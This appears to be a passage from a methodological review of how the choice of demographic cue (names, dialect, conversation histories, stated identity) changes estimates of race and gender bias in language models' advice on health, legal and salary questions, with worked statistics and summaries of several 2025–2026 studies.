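Names, dialogue histories and explicit statements, unlike AAVE, can signal four groups: Black men (BM), Black women (BF), White men (WM) and White women (WF). For each prompt and cue type,

race contrast = (BM + BF)/2 − (WM + WF)/2

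gender contrast = (BF + WF)/2 − (BM + WM)/2

Suppose that when names are the cue, a model answers "Yes" to a prompt 62% of the time for Black men, 72% for Black women, 60% for White men and 66% for White women. The race contrast is 67 − 63 = 4 points, and the gender contrast is 69 − 61 = 8 points. If the no-cue rate is 55%, the four groups' deviations from it are 7, 17, 5 and 11 points, and the contrasts are still 4 and 8. The baseline cancels because each contrast adds it once and subtracts it once. Any effect that is the same for all four groups, such as that of adding a memory note, cancels too.

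The errors in the two contrasts are also uncorrelated if the four averages are independent and equally noisy. A chance increase in the average for Black women raises both contrasts, but an equal increase for Black men raises the race contrast and lowers the gender contrast. If the cues have no effect, the expected correlation between any two contrasts is therefore zero, unlike the correlation between deviation vectors.

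Two contrasts measured with three cue types give six variables and 15 correlations. Each cell below shows what the two variables have in common:

| | Race, names | Gender, names | Race, dialogue | Gender, dialogue | Race, explicit | Gender, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, names | (reliability) | | | | | |
| Gender, names | cue type | (reliability) | | | | |
| Race, dialogue | **race** | neither | (reliability) | | | |
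| Gender, dialogue | neither | **gender** | cue type | (reliability) | | |
| Race, explicit | **race** | neither | **race** | neither | (reliability) | |
| Gender, explicit | neither | **gender** | neither | **gender** | cue type | (reliability) |

The 1959 criteria would then mean the following:

1. The six correlations in bold should be clearly positive. Prompts on which Black names get more "Yes" answers than White names should tend to be those on which Black users' conversations do too.
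2. Each should exceed the "neither" correlations in its row and column. The race gap with names should resemble the race gap with conversations more than it resembles the gender gap with conversations.
3. Each should also exceed the "cue type" correlations for the same variables. Suppose a model reacts to unfamiliar names, and both the Black names and the women's names on a list are less familiar to it. The race and gender contrasts could then correlate because of the names' familiarity.
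4. The pattern of correlations among contrasts should be the same for every cue type. This needs a third contrast, such as age, or the difference between the race gap among women and the race gap among men, which requires no new data.

The comparisons in the second and third criteria should ignore the sign of correlations between race and gender. Subtracting the results for women from those for men, rather than the reverse, would flip those signs without changing the data.

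If a model were perfectly even-handed, the contrasts would contain only noise, and their reliabilities would be about zero. The researcher would see that there were no group differences to correlate, rather than conclude that the cues had failed. An ineffective cue would also give reliabilities near zero, so the study would still need the registration check and control questions. It would also need to report the average contrasts to reveal any constant gap.

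### How many answers the matrix needs

Subtracting one group from another removes most of what the answers have in common, leaving a small difference and a lot of noise. Let s be the standard deviation of the true contrast across prompts, p the rate of "Yes" answers and n the number of answers per prompt for each side of the contrast. Then

reliability = s² / (s² + 2p(1 − p)/n)

Tonneau and colleagues collected 300 answers (100 names with three seeds each) for each combination of prompt, race, open model and name list. If the true race gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02 (two percentage points) and the model answers "Yes" half the time, the reliability is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.00167), or about 0.19. For GPT-5.2, with 100 answers per race, it is about 0.07.

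At a reliability of 0.19, two cue types with identical true contrasts would correlate at only about 0.19. This would still be significantly above zero with as much information as 790 independent prompts, a rough figure for the healthcare questions. Comparing correlations is harder, because true correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 would appear as about 0.10 and 0.06, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 0.05.

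Raising the reliability to 0.80 would take 5,000 answers per prompt for each race. With 4,440 healthcare prompts, that is about 44 million answers for each cue type, although the same answers would also supply the gender contrast.

For open models, reading the probability of "Yes" directly takes much less compute, because the only remaining noise comes from differences between individual names. If the effects of individual names on a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05, 100 names per race give a reliability of about 0.89. Explicit statements would need more wordings than researchers have used so far, because ten wordings per race give a reliability of only about 0.44 if their effects vary as much.

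## How the estimated group difference changes with the cue

Correlating group contrasts prompt by prompt takes millions of answers, but estimating the average contrast takes far fewer. Tonneau and colleagues expressed that average as an outcome ratio, the average outcome for one group divided by the average for another. A ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal. If a model answers "Yes" to 66% of prompts with Black names and 60% of prompts with White names, the ratio is 1.10. If cues were interchangeable, the ratio for a given model and task would be about the same for every cue.

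The table below gives the lowest and highest ratios across cues for each task and model. A cue is discordant if it leads to a different conclusion about the group difference than most cues do.

| Task | Model | Black/White ratios | Discordant race cues | Female/male ratios | Discordant gender cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | GPT-5.2 | 0.993–1.077 | 5 of 8 | 0.985–1.001 | 1 of 7 |
| Healthcare | LLaMA-3.1 | 0.983–1.025 | 1 of 8 | 0.977–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
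| Healthcare | OLMo2 | 1.001–1.075 | 0 of 8 | 0.994–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959–1.024 | 3 of 7 | 0.989–1.019 | 1 of 6 |
| Legal | LLaMA-3.1 | 0.950–1.000 | 1 of 8 | 0.990–1.032 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal | OLMo2 | 0.984–1.063 | 5 of 8 | 1.003–1.046 | 0 of 7 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999–1.018 | 3 of 8 | 0.999–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Salary | LLaMA-3.1 | 0.994–1.015 | 1 of 8 | 0.976–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
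| Salary | OLMo2 | 0.920–1.006 | 4 of 8 | 0.976–1.004 | 2 of 7 |

(These counts include one more cue than the study has sources, for both race and gender, so one source probably contributes two.)

Tonneau and colleagues count a sign reversal when two cues have ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Eight of the nine combinations of task and model contain a reversal for race, and eight of the nine contain one for gender. Discordant cues make up 32.4% of the total for race (23 of 71) and 22.6% for gender (14 of 62). They conclude that an audit with a single cue would get the direction of the difference wrong in a quarter to a third of cases.

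The differences are mostly small. In 14 of the 18 ranges, every cue gives an estimate within 5% of parity. GPT-5.2 answered "Yes" to roughly a third of the legal questions, so its ratio of 0.959 with one cue means about 1.4 percentage points fewer "Yes" answers for Black users, and its ratio of 1.024 with another means about 0.8 points more. On a $90,000 salary, LLaMA-3.1's estimates for race range from $540 less for Black users to $1,350 more, depending on the cue.

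When nearly every answer is "Yes", there can be an important difference between groups even if the ratio is near 1. If a model told 86% of White users to see a doctor, a ratio of 1.077 would mean that it told about 93% of Black users to see one. It would then tell 14% of White users not to go but only about 7% of Black users, which is half the rate.

### How large and how certain the reversals are

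Two cues can count as a reversal even if one shows almost no difference, as long as the other shows a large enough one. LLaMA-3.1's legal advice counts as a reversal for race although its highest ratio rounds to 1.000. Tonneau and colleagues use the same answers as an example of cues that differ in magnitude rather than direction. Only three of the eight race reversals have ratios both at least 1% above parity and at least 1% below it: LLaMA-3.1 on healthcare, and GPT-5.2 and OLMo2 on legal advice. Only two of the eight gender reversals do, both in legal advice.

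Chance alone is unlikely to explain how often the reversals occur. Eight cues form 28 pairs, and one pair is enough for a combination of task and model to show a reversal. If every true ratio were 1, two accurate 95% intervals of equal width would fail to overlap about 0.6% of the time. Across 28 pairs, that would produce a reversal in at most about one combination in six. Unequal widths raise this figure somewhat, but it stays far below the observed eight in nine.

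That calculation is very sensitive to the accuracy of the intervals. If the true standard errors were twice the reported ones, 17% of pairs would fail to overlap by chance, or nearly five pairs in each combination. A bootstrap that resamples answers treats the 100 conversations per race in each dialogue dataset as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from sampling those conversations.

This uncertainty may be large. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed advice questions after thousands of real conversations and found that the recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000 between two conversations. The significant differences between the most distinct demographic groups averaged only $360 and never exceeded $571. If the average salary recommended after each conversation has a standard deviation of $3,000 across conversations, then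 with 100 conversations per race, the difference between the races has a standard error of 3,000 × sqrt(2/100), or about $420. On a $90,000 salary, that gives a 95% interval of about ±0.009 around the ratio, wide enough to cover many of the salary ratios in the table.

### Discordance with the majority

Tonneau and colleagues classify each cue's result as favouring one group, showing parity, or favouring the other group. If most cues favour White users, a cue that shows parity is discordant, but a researcher who used it would miss the difference rather than reverse it. The figures of 32.4% and 22.6% are therefore upper limits on how often a single cue points the opposite way from the majority.

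Some of these disagreements may also arise because the cues have different numbers of answers. In legal advice, each name list has a million prompts and the dialect cue has 5,000. If a model answers "Yes" a third of the time and gives one independent answer per prompt, the 95% interval for the ratio is about ±0.006 for a name list and ±0.055 for dialect. Assuming that parity means an interval containing 1, a true ratio of 1.03 would clearly favour Black users with a name list but would usually count as parity with dialect.

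Estimates can also differ when no cues are discordant. OLMo2's healthcare answers have no discordant race cues, but the ratios run from 1.001 to 1.075. Depending on the cue, a researcher could report a negligible difference or find that the model recommends a doctor 7.5% more often to Black users.

The majority gives names extra weight, because three of the eight race cues are name lists that behave almost identically. For example, all three lists and one dialogue dataset might show parity, while the other dialogue dataset favours White users and explicit statements and dialect both favour Black users. Parity would then have four of the seven votes, making explicit statements and dialect discordant. If each cue type had one vote, explicit statements and dialect would outvote names, and names would be discordant instead.

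In the published counts, the result from dialect differs from the majority result in six of nine combinations of task and model, and the result from dialogue history differs in five. Results from names rarely differ from the majority for race and never do for gender, partly because names make up so much of the majority.

Tonneau and colleagues repeated the calculation with a pooled ratio that gives more weight to precise estimates, and the percentages did not change. That check does not remove the imbalance between cue types, because each name list gets about a hundred times the weight of dialect if precision depends on the number of answers. A better test would average within each cue type first and then weight the types equally.

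### The comparison group for dialect

For most cues, the outcome ratio compares a Black-marked prompt with a White-marked one, so effects common to both largely cancel. The dialect ratio instead compares AAVE prompts with the same prompts in unmarked standard English, so it includes every effect of rewording the question and is closer to a measure of personalization than of bias. This affects the headline range because the lowest race ratio in the table, OLMo2's 0.920 for salaries, comes from dialect.

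Tonneau and colleagues reply that this comparison is common in studies of dialect, and that using a White-marked dialect instead would introduce differences of region or class. They also had the models infer the user's race from unmarked prompts, and LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo2 output "White" for nearly all of these prompts. Tonneau and colleagues take this as evidence that standard English serves as a White baseline. They add that AAVE moves the models away from this default more than any other implicit cue does.

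The reply is only partly convincing. GPT-5.2 answered "Unknown" for unmarked prompts, so the argument doesn't apply to it. It also inferred a Black user from 9.7% of AAVE prompts, compared with 35.6% of prompts with Black names from one of the lists. OLMo2 never inferred a Black user from AAVE, yet of the three models, its dialect ratios are the furthest from parity.

A model that guesses "White" when asked may still treat unmarked prompts differently from White-marked ones. LLaMA-3.1 appears to do this in Tonneau and colleagues' regressions. After controlling for the race it inferred, the model answered "Yes" to unmarked legal questions 7.5 percentage points more often than to questions with White cues. Adjusting for readability reduced this difference to 3.5 points. In the same two regressions, the differences between Black and White cues were 2.0 and 1.5 points. Replacing White-marked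 prompts with unmarked ones can therefore shift a comparison by more than the racial difference it is meant to measure.

Disagreement would remain even without the dialect cue. If the majority conclusions stayed the same, discordance for race would fall from 32.4% to about 27%. The gender comparison has no dialect cue and still has reversals in eight of nine combinations.

### Six cues, ten personas and seven models

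In a study published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Weeber and colleagues compared more groups and more kinds of task than Tonneau and colleagues. They used ten personas, or types of user, each defined by a single attribute. Three were defined by gender, four by race or ethnicity, and three by age. Each model answered questions about healthcare, law, salaries, government benefits and politics. It also judged whether medical claims were true, decided who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit, and wrote about political issues. The seven models were versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are all old now.

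Overall, the correlations between answers to different cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. They exceeded 0.98 for salaries and ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for medical claims. Correlations between different models' answers were lower, at 0.68 to 0.88, so the choice of model affected the answers more than the choice of cue did.

Weeber and colleagues then tested for group differences across eight tasks and three attributes, giving 24 comparisons for each cue. At the 1% level, one comparison was significant when the system prompt gave the user's name, 20 when users stated their own identity, and nine when the cue was a human conversation history. Another cue produced exactly the same set of significant differences between groups in only two of those nine comparisons.

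That last criterion is strict. In healthcare, human conversations led the models to recommend a doctor less often to White users than to Asian, Black or Hispanic users. Stating the user's race in the system prompt produced all three differences in the same direction, but it also produced a significant difference between Asian and Black users, so the results do not count as a match. More results would agree under a looser criterion, but some would still contradict each other outright. The table below shows four of the differences in averages, with asterisks marking those significant at the 1% level.

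| Difference | Identity stated by the user | Identity stated in the system prompt | Human conversations | Name given by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to see a doctor, White minus Black | −8.9 points* | −5.3 points* | −1.3 points* | +0.1 points |
| Accuracy on Reddit disputes, White minus Black | +4.0 points* | +1.1 points* | −1.2 points* | −0.1 points |
| Accuracy on Reddit disputes, men minus non-binary people | +7.1 points* | +2.8 points* | +1.7 points* | +0.5 points |
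| Salary, ages 35–54 minus ages 55 and over | −$2,155* | −$1,580* | +$666* | +$4 |

In the first and third rows, the estimated differences have the same direction across cues but different sizes. A researcher who used stated identity would report a racial difference in medical advice almost seven times as large as a researcher who used human conversations would, and one who used names would report none. In the second and fourth rows, stated identity and human conversations give significant differences with opposite signs.

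Weeber and colleagues report 96 comparisons, each between two groups on one task. At least two cues gave significant differences in 29 of them, and in 10 of those 29, two cues gave significant differences in opposite directions. This is stronger evidence of reversals than Tonneau and colleagues' count, because both of the opposing differences are significant.

However, all ten contradictions involve conversation histories, written by either people or language models, and each persona had only five histories of each kind. The significance tests treat thousands of answers as separate observations, so they don't account for the possibility that a different five conversations could have given a different result. Without conversation histories, only one contradiction would remain. In it, accuracy on Reddit disputes was 0.9 points higher for users aged 35 to 54 than for older users when they stated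 their age, and 0.7 points lower when they gave a name. The finding that stated identity gives many differences and names almost none doesn't depend on the conversations.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, likewise found that stating an identity and signalling it through dialect affected models' refusals differently.

### Raw answers, deviations and contrasts

Correlations above 0.9 and contradictory group differences can come from the same answers. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to four questions at these invented rates:

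| Question | No cue | Black, stated | White, stated | Black, conversation | White, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 94% | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| B | 70% | 78% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| C | 40% | 46% | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| D | 10% | 12% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The raw answers for Black users with the two cues correlate above 0.99 because the answers vary so much from question to question. Subtracting the no-cue rates leaves deviations of (+4, +8, +6, +2) for stated race and (−2, +2, +4, +8) for conversations, which correlate at −0.37. Subtracting White users' answers from Black users' gives an average contrast of +3 points for stated race and −2.5 points for conversations. Researchers could therefore correctly report that the cues agree almost perfectly, have different effects, or show opposite biases, depending on which of these measures they use.

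Each subtraction removes something that the answers have in common. Raw answers contain the question's own tendency to get a "Yes", the shift that a cue gives both groups, and the gap between the groups. Deviations drop the first of these, and contrasts drop the first two. Let Q be the variance of the no-cue rates across questions, M the variance of the shared shift and D the variance of the gap. If these three parts are unrelated, and both the shifts and the gaps are unrelated between two cue types, the raw answers for one group correlate across the cue types at

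r = Q / (Q + M + D/4)

With standard deviations of 30 points for the no-cue rates, 7 for the shared shift and 3 for the gap, the correlation is 900 / 951, or about 0.95. That is within the range Weeber and colleagues found, even though the two cues in this example change the answers in unrelated ways. Noise would lower the correlation. Weeber and colleagues' overall correlations also pool salaries in dollars with answers scored from 0 to 1. Since every salary ranks above every yes-or-no score, pooling raises a rank correlation further.

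Tonneau and colleagues found lower correlations between cue types (0.49 to 0.84), at least partly because they used deviations, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

A change in how a model treats everyone is easy to mistake for a change in bias. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models moral dilemmas that either stated a person's race and gender or hid them in a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, the models were 4.4 percentage points more likely to switch to a decision that harmed the person. But average outcomes became less favourable for men, women, non-binary people and every racial group, and this shared shift could come partly from having to solve a puzzle. The change in bias is the difference between groups in how much their outcomes worsened, which was largest for Hispanic people and smallest for White and Muslim people.

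### Stable differences, null results and newer models

A group difference can keep its direction across models. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,484 résumés to five models in male and female versions with identical qualifications. Each model estimated a salary twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. The average estimate was higher for the male version in all ten cases, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The corresponding female/male ratios range from 0.973 to 0.990, about as far from parity as the lowest gender ratios for salaries in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

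But all ten cases used the same combination of cues, which included names, titles, pronouns and descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions had the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The result therefore holds across models for this combination, but it does not show that each cue alone would lead to the same conclusion.

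In another paper, two cues agreed because neither produced a detectable difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested prompts that either stated a patient's race and sex or gave only a name. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a racial bias that models suppress when a prompt states the patient's race. In their larger study, with 24 configurations of 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

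The agreement is convincing for pain ratings, where every difference was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. It is weaker for opioid prescriptions, because the smaller study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Across model configurations, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

Most of the models in these studies were already old when the results appeared. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction. In hiring,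 the difference in shortlisting between Black and White applicants was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, and the interval barely excluded zero before correction.

These results fit those for older models, where names gave ratios close to parity in Tonneau and colleagues' study and the fewest significant differences in Weeber and colleagues'. These results don't show how the newer models would respond to dialect, an earlier conversation or a stated identity. No published study seems to have compared several cue types in models released since mid-2026.

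## What else a cue carries besides race or gender

Two cues for the same group can give different results because a model recognises the group from only one of them. The results can also differ because each cue changes other things about the prompt, such as its length, its topic or the user's apparent social class. Tonneau and colleagues looked for evidence for both explanations.

### How often the models name the group

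To measure how strongly each cue signals race, the researchers asked the models to label the user in each cued prompt as Black, White or Unknown. The table gives the percentage of Black-cued prompts for which each model labelled the user Black.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.1 |
| AAVE | 14.5 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Names, Rosenman list | 11.2 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
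| Names, Tzioumis list | 4.7 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Names, Elder and Hayes list | 4.7 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Conversations, PRISM | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Conversations, CAD | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

OLMo2 failed to label a third of the users as Black even when the prompt stated that they were Black, so some of its failures must come from the labelling task. The labelling results may therefore understate how well an earlier conversation signals race, although at face value they suggest that it barely does.

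The instructions also make "White" a more likely answer. A model that is unsure is supposed to pick whichever race is more plausible "given U.S. population-level language patterns". Suppose White users are five times as common as Black users, and a name is three times as common among Black people. Seeing the name raises the probability that the user is Black from 17% to 38%, but "White" is still the better guess. A model could therefore pick up a lot of information about race without ever answering "Black".

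LLaMA-3.1's other results suggest that this happened to some extent. With the Rosenman list, it labelled about 11% of users with Black names as Black and, judging by its precision, only about 2% of users with White names. The names clearly affected its guesses, even though it usually guessed "White" for both groups. But base rates cannot explain all of its misses. In New York birth records, 80% of children named Jamal have Black mothers, so a well-informed guesser should guess that a user named Jamal is Black.

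Models do much better when the task is to classify names. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), Dasanaike gave six models names from voter files in Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race. The best accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method that uses surnames and addresses. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that models recovered the intended race from names almost perfectly. Both studies used surnames as well as first names, which helps, but the gap between these results and 5% or 12% is too large to attribute to the names alone.

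Some models also guess far more often than others. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to infer the writer's demographics from 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. GPT-4.1 and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, and GPT-5 almost never did. When models did guess a race, they overwhelmingly chose White. A low share of "Black" labels can therefore result from a weak cue, a model's default answer, or a low rate of guessing.

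### Looking for the group inside the model

Researchers can train a probe instead of asking the model. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class, and trained probes on four models to predict each attribute. They applied the same probes to prompts in which users gave only a name.

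In Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter French model, a randomly chosen prompt with a typically Black surname scored higher on the race probe than one with a typically White surname 98.4% of the time. The equivalent figure for gender, using first names, was 98.9%. These percentages depend only on how the probe ranks the prompts, so a model's tendency to guess "White" does not lower them. The pattern held in all four models, including a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo2. The larger OLMo2 that Tonneau and colleagues tested may therefore encode race from names even though it never labels users with typically Black names as Black.

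A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check for this, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti shifted the models' activations along the direction the race probe had found. The models' guesses about where the user's parents came from then moved between France and Nigeria. The models can evidently use this direction, but the test does not show that they use it when recommending a doctor.

Real conversations gave much weaker results. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model with its reasoning turned off, to infer the demographics of people in 7,481 PRISM conversations. It scored 68.4 out of 100 on ethnicity, lower than the 73.2 it would have got by always choosing the most common group. It beat the most-common-group baseline only for gender and English proficiency.

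They also trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best probes scored around 70 when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing scores about 50. So the activations contain some demographic information, but a probe trained on conversations could get it from their topics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes on prompts that stated the user's race, so their results are better evidence that a name and a stated race have similar effects inside the model. However, their prompts were synthetic, and the users in them introduced themselves by name.

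### Length, tone and reading grade

Cues also differ in ways that have little to do with the group. Tonneau and colleagues measured each prompt's Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Prompts with no cue average about grade 6. AAVE lowers this by 0.7, names raise it by 1.1 to 1.3, and explicit statements raise it by 1.6. Earlier conversations raise it by 4.5 to 5.1. The type of cue accounts for 45% of the variance in grade across all prompts.

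Most of this comes from the format of the cues. The memory note adds about six words without a full stop, which lengthens the first sentence and makes a question about headaches harder to read, while a name does not. A conversation raises the average length from 42 words to 182 or 288 and makes the tone much more positive and polite, largely because the prompt includes a chatbot's replies. These changes are similar for Black and White users, so they can make the deviations for two cue types disagree without creating a gap between groups. Dialect is the exception because it has no White counterpart.

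### Predicting answers from cues and guesses

Tonneau and colleagues then tested which of these differences predict the models' answers. For each model and task they fitted a regression of this form:

answer = a + b × (model guesses Black) + c × (cue is Black) + d × (reading grade) + error

The intercept a is a prompt fixed effect, meaning that every question has its own. The regression therefore compares answers to the same question under different cues, and a question that always gets a "Yes" cannot distort the comparison. (There are also terms for guesses of "Unknown" and for prompts without a cue.) The coefficients for the yes-or-no tasks are in percentage points:

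| Model and task | Guesses Black (b) | Black cue (c) | One reading grade (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, healthcare | +5.0 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1, legal | +4.2 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1, salary | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo2, healthcare | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| OLMo2, legal | +4.8 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| OLMo2, salary | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |
| GPT-5.2, healthcare | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.2, legal | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
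| GPT-5.2, salary | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |

Reading grade is a significant predictor in all nine regressions. The model's guess is significant in seven, and in each of these its coefficient is larger than that of the race the cue was meant to signal. In the other two, which cover GPT-5.2's healthcare and legal answers, the cued race is significant and the guess is not. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour follows their own inferences more closely than the intended signal.

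For LLaMA-3.1, these variables explain only 4.5% of the within-question variation in healthcare answers, 4.8% in legal answers and 0.1% in salaries. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the prompts probably matter. But low percentages are also normal when each observation is a single yes-or-no answer. If half the prompts had an 80% chance of a "Yes" and the other half 90%, which half a prompt was in would explain just 2% of the variation, even though a ten-point difference would matter to users.

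The regressions leave out cue type, which makes the coefficients hard to interpret. OLMo2 labelled users Black almost only when a memory note in the prompt stated their race, so its coefficient for guessing Black mostly reflects the difference between prompts with those notes and all other prompts. The reading-grade coefficient partly reflects whether the prompt included an earlier conversation, because conversations have by far the highest reading grades.

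### A dialect effect without a racial guess

OLMo2 never labelled a writer of AAVE as Black, but the dialect still raised its rate of "Yes" answers by about 8% in healthcare and 4% in legal advice, and lowered the salaries it recommended by 8%. Tonneau and colleagues take this as proof that a cue can change a model's behaviour through linguistic form alone, with no measurable inference about race.

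This is good evidence that a model's behaviour can be inconsistent with its stated guess, but weaker evidence that OLMo2 encodes nothing about race, because no one probed its activations on these prompts.

Reading grade does not explain the effect either. AAVE lowers the grade by 0.7. Based on OLMo2's coefficients, that drop should make a "Yes" slightly less likely in healthcare and legal advice and lower salaries by about $260, whereas 8% of a $90,000 salary is $7,200. Something else about the dialect must be responsible, such as its grammar, spelling or association with Black speakers.

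To separate the effect of wording from that of inferred race, Tonneau and colleagues ran another set of regressions on the AAVE prompts alone. The model's guess about race was significant in three of the six cases where they could estimate its effect, and they conclude that dialect works partly through each route. But these regressions have no prompt fixed effects, so they compare answers to different questions. LLaMA-3.1 recommended $11,057 less when it guessed that the writer was Black, while GPT-5.2 recommended $6,214 more. Differences this large could easily arise because the models guess "Black" more often for some jobs than for others.

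### The guess is a result of the cue

A more general problem is that Tonneau and colleagues controlled which cue each prompt contained but not which race the model guessed. Any feature of the cue that affects both the guess and the answer can therefore make the guess seem to influence the answer, even if it doesn't.

Suppose unusual names make a model eight percentage points more likely to recommend a doctor, and its guess about race has no effect. Of 100 Black names, 50 are unusual, and the model guesses "Black" for 10 of these and for 2 of the familiar names. Unusual names then make up 83% of the names it guesses are Black and 45% of the rest, so it recommends a doctor about three points more often when it guesses "Black". In a regression on the guess, this difference would appear as an effect of inferred race.

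Adding controls helps only if they capture the property responsible for the effect. Before Tonneau and colleagues controlled for reading grade, OLMo2's guess of "Black" predicted a decrease of 1.7 points in favourable legal answers. With reading grade included, it predicted an increase of 4.8 points. They later added length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, which cut LLaMA-3.1's legal coefficient from 4.1 points to 0.4 and raised OLMo2's salary coefficient from $339 to $1,310. Most of the significant coefficients remained significant, as they stress, but estimates that change this much are a poor guide to the size of the effect of inferred race.

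### Conversation topic

Neplenbroek and colleagues started from the finding about readability and looked for stronger predictors. They placed 50 questions from each of five areas of advice after each of 34,532 English conversations from PRISM and CAD, and recorded the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. The salary gaps between groups were small, at about $360, and so were the significant gaps in the other areas, which averaged at most 2.5 percentage points, or little more than one question in 50.

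They then predicted each conversation's average outcome from the user's demographics and a long list of features, including emotion, politeness, readability, word choice and topic. They used elastic net, a type of regression that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors towards zero. Topic was generally the strongest predictor, and always the strongest in CAD. The regression explained 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations after CAD conversations. This is far higher than Tonneau and colleagues' 0.1%, partly because averaging over 50 questions removes most of the noise and the differences between jobs.

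Some topics have understandable effects. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had discussed budgets or looking for a job got lower ones. Other effects are stranger. Talking about pets made a model more likely to tell the user to see a doctor. Conversations about abortion led to more favourable legal advice from Gemma and less favourable advice from Qwen.

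A direct comparison for Gemma shows how little the user's group adds. The figures are the average differences in recommended salary between two PRISM users, averaged over all the demographic attributes:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds about $180 to the difference, while changing the group adds $3 to $14. But most of the difference is there even when the topic and group are the same. PRISM has only 22 topic categories, so two conversations in the same category can still be about quite different things.

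The topic of a conversation can produce a gap between groups without the model inferring anything about the user. Younger people in PRISM talk about job searches more often, and job searches lower the recommended salary, so younger users get slightly lower recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues call topic a proxy for demographics in this sense. When they told Llama and Qwen to avoid bias based on user characteristics, the number of significant group differences fell from 13 to 1 for political questions but stayed at 12 for salaries and 10 for government benefits. One might expect this if the salary and benefits gaps do not come from judgements about who the user is.

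Their statistical test of the proxy explanation is less convincing. When topic was added to the regressions, the median reduction in the influence of demographic features averaged 14%. The reductions averaged about 7% for PRISM, where people chose what to discuss, and about 21% for CAD, where most received an opening prompt. If topics mattered because groups choose different ones, the reduction should be larger in PRISM. Elastic net may simply shrink demographic coefficients more when a strong predictor is added.

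When conversations are used as a racial cue, each of the 100 conversations per group also introduces a topic. Topics in PRISM differ between groups, so a racial gap measured with it could come from the topics that happened to be in each sample.

### What names suggest about a person

People draw many conclusions from a name, even though names look like cleaner cues because only one word differs between groups. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) used New York birth records to find names that differ in class but not in race. About 92% of children named DaQuan have Black mothers, and the share is about the same for Jabari. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

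Gaddis asked thousands of Americans which race they associated with different names. They were less likely to recognise a name as Black if the mothers who chose it tended to be more educated. A researcher who wants a strong racial signal will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer background. Such names are also unrepresentative, since only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name more common among Black families than White ones.

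Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, measured the impressions that names give in five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 names. Respondents thought that people with typically Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with typically White names. When the researchers stated the person's highest qualification in one survey, respondents still assigned a lower class to people with Black names, although the gap was much smaller for people with an Ivy League degree.

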